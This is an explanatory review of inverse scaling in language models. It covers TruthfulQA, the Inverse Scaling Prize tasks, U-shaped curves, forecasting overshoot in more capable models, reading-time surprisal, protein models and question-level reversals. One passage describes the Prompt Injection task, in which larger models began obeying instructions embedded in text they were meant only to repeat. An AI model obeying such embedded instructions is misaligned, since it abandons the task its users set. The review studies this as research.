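Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they couldn't avoid answering, so evasive answers don't fully explain why scores fell with size. No model did significantly better than random guessing on this version.

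The choice of questions worked against GPT-3 in particular. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. On those 380, the largest GPT-3 still had a lower average truth score than the smallest (0.28 against 0.38), but it beat the 6.7-billion-parameter version, which it had trailed on the full set. The filtering therefore explains a small part of the decline. Awkward wording explains little of it, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia.

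### Why Gopher and Chinchilla improved

A few months later, Rae and colleagues found the opposite trend on the multiple-choice version. Accuracy in the Gopher family rose with size in all four versions of the prompt they tried. With Lin and colleagues' prompt, accuracy was 22.5% at 1.4 billion parameters, 25.3% at 7.1 billion and 27.3% at 280 billion. With the answer choices in the prompt and ten worked examples, the three models scored 22.0%, 22.9% and 43.7%.

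Rae and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had done badly because its mistakes had shaped the test, or because they had presented the choices to Gopher differently. The format can't be the whole reason, since Gopher's scores also rose with size when it was given the original prompt. Lin and colleagues point instead to Gopher's training text, which its developers had filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources.

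Chinchilla, with about the same training budget as Gopher, did much better still. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 43.6% without worked examples and 66.7% with ten, compared with 29.5% and 43.7% for Gopher. They conclude that better modelling of the training text can by itself bring large gains on this test, which is almost the opposite of the original prediction.

A small change after pretraining can also reverse the trend. Anthropic's early models became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. After Anthropic trained them to behave as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, truthfulness rose with size among the largest ones. Pretraining had evidently given the larger models the knowledge to do better, but had not trained them to answer questions truthfully.

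Lin and colleagues also extended a straight line through the scores of three InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The line predicted a score of only 48% for a model with 10²⁰ parameters. They expected faster progress in practice, and Chinchilla soon reached 58.5% with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters, though it was given five worked examples. More recent small models score in the same range. *CHAIR*, a 2025 study of how to reduce false answers, gives baseline scores of 41% for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and 48% for Mistral 7B.

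### A prize for finding exceptions

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models score worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions each, along with the scores of several GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trend wasn't specific to GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, because swapping the true and false labels on a quiz would make larger models score worse in almost any model family. Their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

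*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the contest's 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it identified would matter in real use. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the declines in scores on the 11 winning tasks.

Sometimes a model's memory of its training text overrides the prompt. One prompt in the Memo Trap task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have memorized the saying better and choose "fonder" more often. Scores fell steadily with size in most of the model families tested.

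Models may also imitate people's mistakes in reasoning. One item in the Modus Tollens task states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must say whether it follows that John has no pet. That conclusion is valid, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and so did the larger models. Accuracy in most model families dropped from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. These scores probably exaggerate the decline, because the correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "yes", so a model that leans slightly towards "no" scores close to zero.

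A third cause is an easier task that resembles the real one, which McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task. To make NeQA, two entrants used a program to add "not" to the questions in an existing multiple-choice quiz. One item asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models score about as well as random guessing. Larger models tend to answer as if the "not" were missing, choosing "dog" here, so they score worse than guessing. In many model families this began at around 10²² operations of training compute.

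Finally, worked examples can be correct but misleading. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten examples in which everyone who took a good bet won and everyone who took a bad one lost. In one of the questions that follow, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The average result of that bet is a loss of $46.70, so taking it was a mistake. A model that has learned from the examples to judge by the outcome will answer that David was right.

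Another task in the contest, Prompt Injection, showed the opposite pattern. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations, as they learned to copy the pattern, and then got worse, as they began to obey the instructions they should have ignored.

### Larger models and the U-shaped curve

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of PaLM, a family of Google language models, on all 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Scores rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra and kept falling on the other four tasks: Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown and Prompt Injection.

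Wei and colleagues think distractor tasks explain the recovery. Suppose every question has two options. A model does the real task on a share t of the questions and is right, does the distractor task on a share d and is wrong, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2.

In an invented example, a small model that can do neither the real task nor the distractor task guesses and scores 50%. A medium-sized model that does the distractor task on 70% of questions, does the real task on 10% and guesses on the rest scores 20%. A large model that notices the "not" on 80% of questions, misses it on 15% and guesses on the rest scores 82.5%. Accuracy falls while the share of questions on which models do the distractor task grows faster than the share on which they do the real task, and recovers once the real task's share grows faster.

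This explanation accounts well for NeQA, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. It also fits some causes better than others. A model might learn to notice a negation or to disregard ten misleading examples. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to predict what will happen when the wrong answer comes from memorised text or imitation, because more training strengthens those habits.

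McKenzie and colleagues also object to calling some of these results "U-shaped", because the term covers any curve that turns upwards, even if it never gets back to where it started. The largest PaLM still scored below small ones on Memo Trap, NeQA, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, which asks a model to repeat a sentence without fixing its errors. Wei and colleagues accept the general point, and note that the best scores on several tasks were close to chance or worse.

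On the published trends, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat the 62-billion-parameter one on seven of the 11 tasks, but it beat the smallest, with 1 billion, on three at most. The smaller model usually wins on fewer tasks as the gap in size widens, but here it won on more, because the smallest model hadn't yet learned what misled the larger ones. Some of its wins are weak evidence of skill, since Memo Trap, for example, is easier for a model that has never learned the saying "Absence makes the heart grow fonder."

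### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

When Wei and colleagues put one worked example in each prompt, the trend changed on all four tasks where scores had still been falling with model size. It became flat on Redefine and U-shaped on the other three. The largest PaLM scored higher on all four than it had without an example. But on six of the 11 tasks, it still scored lower than the smallest PaLM, or not much higher.

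Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example helped more. Scores on NeQA, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression and Redefine now rose with model size, although on Redefine this was partly because the small models got worse. On Modus Tollens, models of every size scored almost 100%. The example could have given away that the answer was "yes", but the same example without the reasoning had not produced similar scores. Memo Trap was the only task where the score still dipped slightly at the largest size.

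Someone had to write a suitable example for each task, which ordinary users rarely do. More examples don't reliably help. McKenzie and colleagues gave Anthropic's and DeepMind's models up to 72 examples, which improved the trend on most tasks. But it lowered scores on Sig Figs, a test of rounding, in every model family they tried, and Anthropic's models still got worse with size on Memo Trap.

### Decline during a single training run

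Comparing models of different sizes doesn't show whether training on more text can have the same effect. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested this with eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each model on ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, at eight points in training from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. Between the first and last points, each model's training compute grew 75-fold while its size stayed the same.

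Scores clearly fell during training on five of the 12 tasks: Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression (in which a model must break a repeating pattern when told to) and both versions of TruthfulQA. On these tasks, larger models' scores fell further. Three other tasks showed signs of decline, but only in the largest one or two models. On Resisting Correction, the 12-billion-parameter model was among the best until late in training, when its score dropped.

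Pythia has only one run per size, and the researchers chose tasks already known for inverse scaling, so the five-out-of-12 result can't be generalized to all tasks. The models were also small, and by the 6ND formula the largest used about 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the compute used for the largest PaLM. Pythia's falling scores on a task like Hindsight Neglect could recover with more compute.

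McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters through 400 billion tokens and saw similar declines, along with some messier patterns. On Modus Tollens, scores flipped several times within one run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the same instability on a test in which models see examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

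### How newer models do on the same tasks

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did well on several tasks that earlier models had done poorly on. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. On Memo Trap, though, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

No one seems to have published a retest of all 11 tasks on several sizes of model from one 2025 or 2026 family. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They ran nine of the tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, but they varied how long the models reasoned before answering and did not compare model sizes.

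| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM up to 540 billion parameters | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Memory overrides prompt | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Below chance | Longer reasoning helps o4-mini and o3; reasoning lowers Sonnet 4's score |
| Resisting Correction | Memory overrides prompt | U-shaped, largest below smallest | No score reported | Longer reasoning helps all three |
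| Redefine | Memory overrides prompt | Falls | No score reported | Longer reasoning helps Sonnet 4; others stable |
| Prompt Injection | Memory overrides prompt | Falls | No score reported | Not tested |
| Modus Tollens | Imitation | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Nearly 100% | Above 98% |
| NeQA | Distractor task | U-shaped, largest below smallest | No score reported | Stable |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | U-shaped | No score reported | Not tested |
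| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | Falls | Good | Stable |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | Falls | Mixed | Longer reasoning helps Sonnet 4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | U-shaped | 100% | Nearly perfect for most |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Rises | Nearly 100% | Nearly perfect for most |

Modus Tollens and the two tasks with misleading examples look close to solved. Models have had the most persistent trouble with Memo Trap. It was GPT-4's clearest failure, and the only one of the nine tasks on which Gema and colleagues report that reasoning lowered a model's score.

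These results fit the idea that most of the 11 declines were temporary, but they can't establish it. Without scores for several sizes of the same model family, we can't tell whether a larger current model beats a smaller one on these tasks. The newer models also differ from PaLM in their post-training and their ability to reason at length. The questions have been public since 2022, so some models may have seen them in training.

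### What a search for exceptions can show about how common they are

The contest showed that larger models in 2022 did worse than smaller ones on some reasonable tasks, even within a family of models trained the same way. The 11 tasks have clear answers and are easy for people, and the declines appeared in model families that the entrants couldn't test in advance.

The Inverse Scaling Prize provides almost no evidence of how often larger models do worse. Eleven of its 99 entries (11%) won, but the entrants were looking for tasks where larger models do worse and had seen GPT-3's scores before they entered. The judges also considered how important each task was, so some of the 88 losing entries may have shown real declines.

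The number of exceptions is somewhat arbitrary because people can create more. The program that made NeQA could add "not" to a hundred other quizzes and perhaps produce a hundred more exceptions. The largest Gopher tied or lost on 16 of its 152 tasks, or 10.5%. On the published trends, it also did worse than a smaller Gopher on all 11 prize tasks. Adding those would raise the figure to 27 of 163, or 16.6%, without any change in the models.

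Estimating how often scores fall with size requires a set of tasks that weren't chosen for their results. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) comes closer to this by using ordinary benchmarks for open models that handle images and text. It compared smaller and larger models of the same family on individual parts of each benchmark, and 375 of the 10,434 comparisons (3.6%) showed inverse scaling. That figure depends on how large a drop counts. At the level of single questions, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 3.9% to 11.3% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

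The way the organisers chose the tasks also makes recovery look more typical than it may be. They picked tasks on which scores were falling at the sizes then available, so any change of direction in larger models could only be a levelling off or a recovery. Nobody had a reason to enter a task on which scores were still rising but would fall later. Prompt Injection is one such task, but a contest designed around small models would miss most others.

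People who look for failures in newer systems still find them. When the old prize tasks showed little decline with longer reasoning, Gema and colleagues wrote new ones. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, reads several irrelevant probability puzzles, and then has to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The extra compute here went into answering rather than training, but the result suggests that when models solve one list of exceptions, we learn little about how many others remain.

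## Tasks where more capable models still do worse

Newer models have largely solved many of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but more capable models, including some released in 2026, still seem to do worse at a kind of forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as daily infections in an epidemic. For distant dates, the more capable models usually scored worse under one standard scoring rule, but the same forecasts scored better under another.

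Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, so most of their comparisons mix the effects of training compute with those of data, post-training and release date. One experiment, on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, separates the effect of size from that of post-training.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. If a model gives an event a probability p, its score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

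The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for forecasts of a number. It adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the number be above z?":

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be z or less, and H(z) is 1 if the actual number is z or less and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two towns each have an outbreak. One fades to 100 cases a week and the other grows to 1,000. A cautious model gives each town an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 1,000. A bold model gives each town a 50% chance of 100 cases and a 50% chance of 10,000. The Brier score measures how well each model predicts whether a town will have more than 500 cases.

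| Score (lower is better) | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, fading town | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Brier, growing town | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Average Brier | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| CRPS, fading town | 36 | 2,475 |
| CRPS, growing town | 576 | 2,475 |
| Average CRPS | 306 | 2,475 |

The bold model has the better Brier score because it gives growth a higher probability, and this score doesn't depend on how far above 500 its forecast goes. Its CRPS is eight times worse because the model gave a 50% chance of passing each threshold up to 10,000, and neither town passed 1,000.

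### Simulated games and epidemics

Some of the forecasts were about Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players start a game, and the model gets a report on it at turn 60. The model then predicts quantities such as each civilisation's treasury at later turns, up to turn 270. For each quantity, it estimates five values that the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. Every game is new, so the answers can't be in the training text.

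Merrill and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy, as measured by CRPS, for forecasts 30 turns ahead. At 210 turns it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse, though the 95% range (−0.72 to −0.02) only just excludes zero. The correlation was negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which often fall during a game, and positive for overall score and number of technologies, which can't fall.

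Most of the change came from the models' high estimates. On the four quantities that often fall, the correlation for 90th-percentile forecasts went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for 10th-percentile forecasts stayed roughly flat. The more capable models raised their high estimates to follow the growth but changed their low ones little. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the outcome.

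To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure slowed their spread. The models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 in a control with linear growth and the same kind of sudden drop, and it stayed positive when the drop was permanent.

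A sudden drop is therefore not enough to cause the problem. Merrill and colleagues didn't test accelerating growth that never reverses, but bold extrapolation would probably score well on such data.

### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

The Llama 3.1 experiment used models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series, ten times each. The table gives their CRPS at 210 steps. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of series.

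| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Before post-training, the larger model's median error on the epidemics was 3.6 times the smaller model's. Post-training raised the smaller model's median error by only 19% but multiplied the larger model's by 34. It also increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Size and post-training therefore both increase the error, and together they increase it more than either does alone. Training data is a less likely cause because both models belong to the same generation.

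This is the best evidence in the study that a larger training budget can itself make these forecasts worse, but it comes from only one family of models. The models also had to continue a bare list of numbers, which is an odd use of a model trained for conversation. In the main study, by contrast, models received instructions and gave percentiles.

### Measles, influenza and the effect of a label

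The pattern also appears in real data. For long-range forecasts, the correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 infections in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas before the 2008 crash, and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues picked these cases knowing the growth had ended, so the results can't show how often these forecasts go wrong in practice.

Their measles test largely avoids this problem. It uses 1,339 series, each for one state and one season, covering every US measles season from 1928 to 1962 with enough data. The models received case counts for the first 12 weeks of each season. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 (95% range −0.69 to −0.03) for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

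Influenza did not show the effect. On recent US surveillance data the correlation was +0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. On historical epidemics it was +0.22, but that test included only seven models. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that only very fast growth would cause the effect, and flu outbreaks rise less steeply than the worst measles outbreaks. The null result fits that prediction, although tests this small could also miss a real effect.

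The prompts in all these tests gave numbers without labels. When the prompt named the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of this improvement may come from memorization, since the more capable models could have learned the course of the pandemic in training. For measles, adding one sentence saying the numbers described a communicable disease changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. This is the closest thing to a fix in the study, and it can't depend on recall of a particular outbreak, because the sentence didn't name the disease, state or year.

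Labels made no difference for hyperinflation, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when Merrill and colleagues asked them directly about the episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped somewhat with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

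### How much a few huge errors matter

CRPS has no upper limit, so one absurd forecast can outweigh hundreds of reasonable ones. The simulated epidemics had populations of at most a million people. Without trimming, the average error of the post-trained 405B Llama model was 3.9 × 10⁵⁴. (The model couldn't have known the population, because it saw only numbers.)

Rank correlations limit the influence of any one very bad model, but each model's rank still depends on its average over all the series, and a few series can dominate that average. Merrill and colleagues give medians only for the Llama experiment. The larger model's median error was also higher in that experiment, so its typical forecast did get worse. By contrast, nearly all the damage from post-training the 70B model was in the series with the largest errors.

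The measles result looks more fragile. At 20 weeks, five models had average errors above 100,000 cases. At 16 weeks, three Mistral models, among the less capable ones in the study, had average errors of about 400. Without those three, the 16-week correlation shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant. But it strengthens to −0.53 when only the most capable model from each of 16 groups of related releases is kept.

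Most of the measles forecasts were too low. At 16 weeks, actual cases exceeded the models' 90th-percentile forecast 79% of the time on average, when they should have exceeded it 10% of the time. More capable models came closer to 10%. Their large overestimates must therefore come from a minority of series, which is hard to reconcile with the study's explanation that these models lose points on the many routine seasons.

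This also helps explain why the same forecasts do well under a threshold score. Merrill and colleagues turned the measles forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, ranging from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that 10% exceeded. The more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Since CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, these models' worse CRPS results probably come from thresholds higher than almost any state's actual case count. In the games, too, forecasts of the four quantities that often fall gave a correlation of −0.51 under CRPS and +0.50 when each forecast was converted to a single yes-or-no question.

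Both scores are valid. If a forecast is far too high, a health department that orders supplies in proportion to it would order far too much, while one deciding whether cases will exceed its hospital capacity might not be affected. But the evidence that more capable models overshoot further is much stronger than the evidence that they are worse forecasters in general.

A compromise is to score forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast ten times too high counts the same whether the true number is 100 or 100,000. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends such transformations because the largest numbers otherwise dominate the CRPS. With base-10 logarithms, the bold model's average in the two-town example is 0.50 and the cautious model's 0.34, so the bold model is still worse, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of eight.

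*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark built on the same game, took this approach. It used logarithms for treasury and population, and limited how much one very bad set of forecasts could lower a model's score. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on forecasts 60 to 300 turns ahead. Numerical forecasts improved with capability in all three settings, with rank correlations of +0.84, +0.67 and +0.92. The benchmark also changed the game's rules and used different models and a different capability index, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the opposite result.

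More capable models were hardly better at another of the benchmark's tasks, ranking civilisations by hidden traits such as aggression. The correlations with capability were between −0.03 and +0.11. This may be weak evidence about the models, because even a statistical program with privileged information ordered only 59% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Word probabilities and reading times

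People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word in its context. They predict reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add surprisal and see how much the predictions improve.

For years, models that were better at predicting text also gave surprisals (measures of how unexpected each word is) that matched human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people reading stories and eye movements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the match to both sets of data got worse with each increase in model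 size.

The larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. If a small model gives a rare name a probability of one in 1,000, its surprisal is 6.9. A larger model trained on far more text about the subject might give it one in 10, for a surprisal of 2.3. It would predict only a slight delay, but most readers don't have that knowledge, so they slow down more.

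Both model size and training data contribute to the effect. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) reports that it is strongest for the rarest words, which models of every size learn late in training and larger models learn better. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the match with human reading times begins to worsen after about two billion words of training, a tiny amount by current standards. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that the effect persists in models whose training text excluded the test passages, so memorisation does not explain it.

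The effect occurs without post-training, and post-training doesn't reliably change it. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), training to follow instructions tended to worsen the match for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 but slightly improve it for Falcon.

The newest test shows that the effect also depends on what people read. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The table shows how much each model's surprisals improved predictions of total reading time. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

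| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel and among the worst for the other two. All five models were trained on the same text, so size alone can cause the decline, but evidently not for every kind of reading. The novel may be an exception because it contains fewer specialised names and facts that a model has learned but a reader hasn't, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

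Researchers have found ways to improve the match between a model's probabilities and human reading times without training a smaller model. One is to flatten the probabilities, making the model less confident. This improved the usual measure of fit by up to 89% in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023). Another is to take probabilities from a model's intermediate layers, before it has finished processing the text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that these matched reading times better than the final probabilities did in a test of 30 models. However, the researchers chose the best layer using the same data they scored it on, which probably exaggerates the gain. Either method could restore the advantage of size only if it helped larger models more than smaller ones.

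A poor match doesn't mean that a larger model predicts text badly, only that its expectations are less like a human reader's.

### Predicting the effects of mutations

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. Many of them train by filling in hidden amino acids. To judge a mutation, a researcher hides that position and compares the probabilities of the new and original amino acids, a method that *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sets out:

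score = log p(mutant) − log p(original).

If the model gives the original 30% and the mutant 3%, the score is −2.3, which suggests the mutation is harmful. The usual benchmark, ProteinGym, compares such scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements.

Size helps on ProteinGym only up to a point. In ESM2, a widely used family with up to 15 billion parameters, the 650-million-parameter model does slightly better than the largest ones. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that mutation predictions in smaller ESM2 models improve fairly steadily from layer to layer, while models with 650 million parameters or more already predict well by their middle layers and improve little after that.

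A likely explanation is that the models' probabilities reflect how common sequences are in nature as well as whether they work. Only some of the possible proteins have ever evolved, and databases contain far more relatives of some than of others. A larger model can learn these patterns in more detail, which makes it better at filling in natural sequences but not necessarily at judging a mutation that has never occurred in nature. Post-training can't be responsible, because the ESM2 models had none.

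More data doesn't reliably help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared models trained the same way on each year's release of a large protein database from 2011 to 2024. The models' ProteinGym scores went up and down from year to year with no steady improvement.

Larger protein models still do better on some tasks. In *ProtLingo* (2026), they generally scored highest at predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. The models in that test were also trained on the task itself, whereas the ProteinGym scores come directly from the probabilities learned in pretraining.

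Protein models benefit more from other kinds of information than from greater size. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes gains from giving models related sequences, the protein's structure or a few laboratory measurements. *MutAtlas* (2026) describes a method that trains ESM2 further on predictions from structure-based and physics-based models. The method improves the mid-sized version, which has 650 million parameters, but it is unclear whether the same training would make the larger versions perform better than the mid-sized one again.

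## Questions that only the smaller model answers correctly

A test score gives the share of questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. If a smaller model scores 80% and a larger one 90%, the larger model may have answered all the same questions correctly plus ten more in every 100, or it may have answered 15 more correctly and missed five that the smaller model got right. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

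Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared models of different sizes from BERT, a family of early language models. They tested a copy of BERT-Large and the smaller BERT-Base on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Only BERT-Large was right on 7% of the questions, and only BERT-Base was right on another 4.5%.

Luck could explain nearly all of those losses. Two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning disagreed on about 8% of the questions, although their total scores were 0.1 points apart. Each copy could therefore be the only one to answer correctly on up to about 4% of the questions.

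To average out this luck, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each model five times, giving 50 fine-tuned models per size. They could then measure each size's accuracy on a single question as the share of its 50 models that answered correctly.

### A baseline for luck

Even with 50 copies, the smaller model will do better on some questions by chance. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues put five of the small pretrained models and five of the large ones in one group, and the other five of each in a second group. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so any difference between them on a question is due to chance.

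Let D(t) be the share of questions on which the larger model's accuracy is at least t lower than the smaller model's, and D′(t) the share with an equally large gap between the mixed groups. Then, on average over the random choices in training,

share of questions on which the larger model is truly worse ≥ D(t) − D′(t).

The inequality holds because, on a question where the larger model is truly at least as good, a large gap in the wrong direction is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the real ones. Such questions therefore can't make D(t) exceed D′(t) on average, and any excess must come from questions on which the larger model is worse.

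Zhong and colleagues compared BERT-Mini, the smallest version, with BERT-Large. BERT-Large's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower on 4.22% of the MNLI questions, while the mixed groups showed a drop that large on 0.35%. Subtracting the second figure from the first implies that BERT-Large was worse on at least 3.87% of the questions, even though its overall score was 10 points higher. For this estimate, they combined the five fine-tuned copies from each pretraining run into one, because copies that share a run aren't independent. They chose the 40-point threshold after seeing the results, which they estimate inflates the figure by at most a tenth.

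A more standard method, which tests every question separately and then corrects for the number of tests, found only 1.9% with the same ten runs. It needs strong evidence on each question, whereas the method with mixed groups only needs an estimate of how many losses luck would produce in total.

Some of the larger model's apparent losses were due to errors in the test. The study's first author checked a mixed sample of ordinary questions and questions that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong, without knowing which were which. The official answer was clearly correct for 86% of the ordinary questions and 66% of the other group. That group made up 0.91% of MNLI, so those with a clearly correct official answer come to about 0.6% of the test. Zhong and colleagues could not find a pattern among them.

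### Noise in newer models

A model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Comparing two models question by question removes much of the data noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for models with similar scores. This method can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing total scores can.

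Prediction noise takes repeated runs to average out. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models that automate medical assessment, cites a re-evaluation of leading models over three runs. In 83% of cases, the ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority of the three runs. (This doesn't mean that 83% of pairs changed places, since one pair is enough to count.)

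### Counting disagreements

*On the Limits of Scale* applies the question-by-question comparison to models that handle both images and text. It covers 19 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2), ranging from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks.

The largest of the six Qwen models, with 235 billion parameters, had the highest score on every benchmark, so it is the best of them at every task if each benchmark counts as one task. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it scored 68.8%, against 66.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model scored 13 points higher on Jigsaw, one of BLINK's 14 parts, and 15 points higher on Forensic Detection, another part, in which the model must pick the real photograph out of four pictures.

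Each Jigsaw question shows a picture with a missing corner and two pieces that might fill it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored 84% on the 150 questions, and a 30-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The smaller model correctly answered 45 questions that the larger one got wrong, while the reverse happened on nine.

McNemar's test estimates how likely such a lead would be by luck alone. It ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because these don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the 54 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a given model would win 45 or more of them about once in 2.7 million tries.

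The researchers counted a reversal whenever the smaller model had a net lead of at least five on a part with 20 or more questions. By this definition, 375 of the 10,434 comparisons were reversals. The larger model led by at least five in 5,000 comparisons, and neither model led by that much in the rest.

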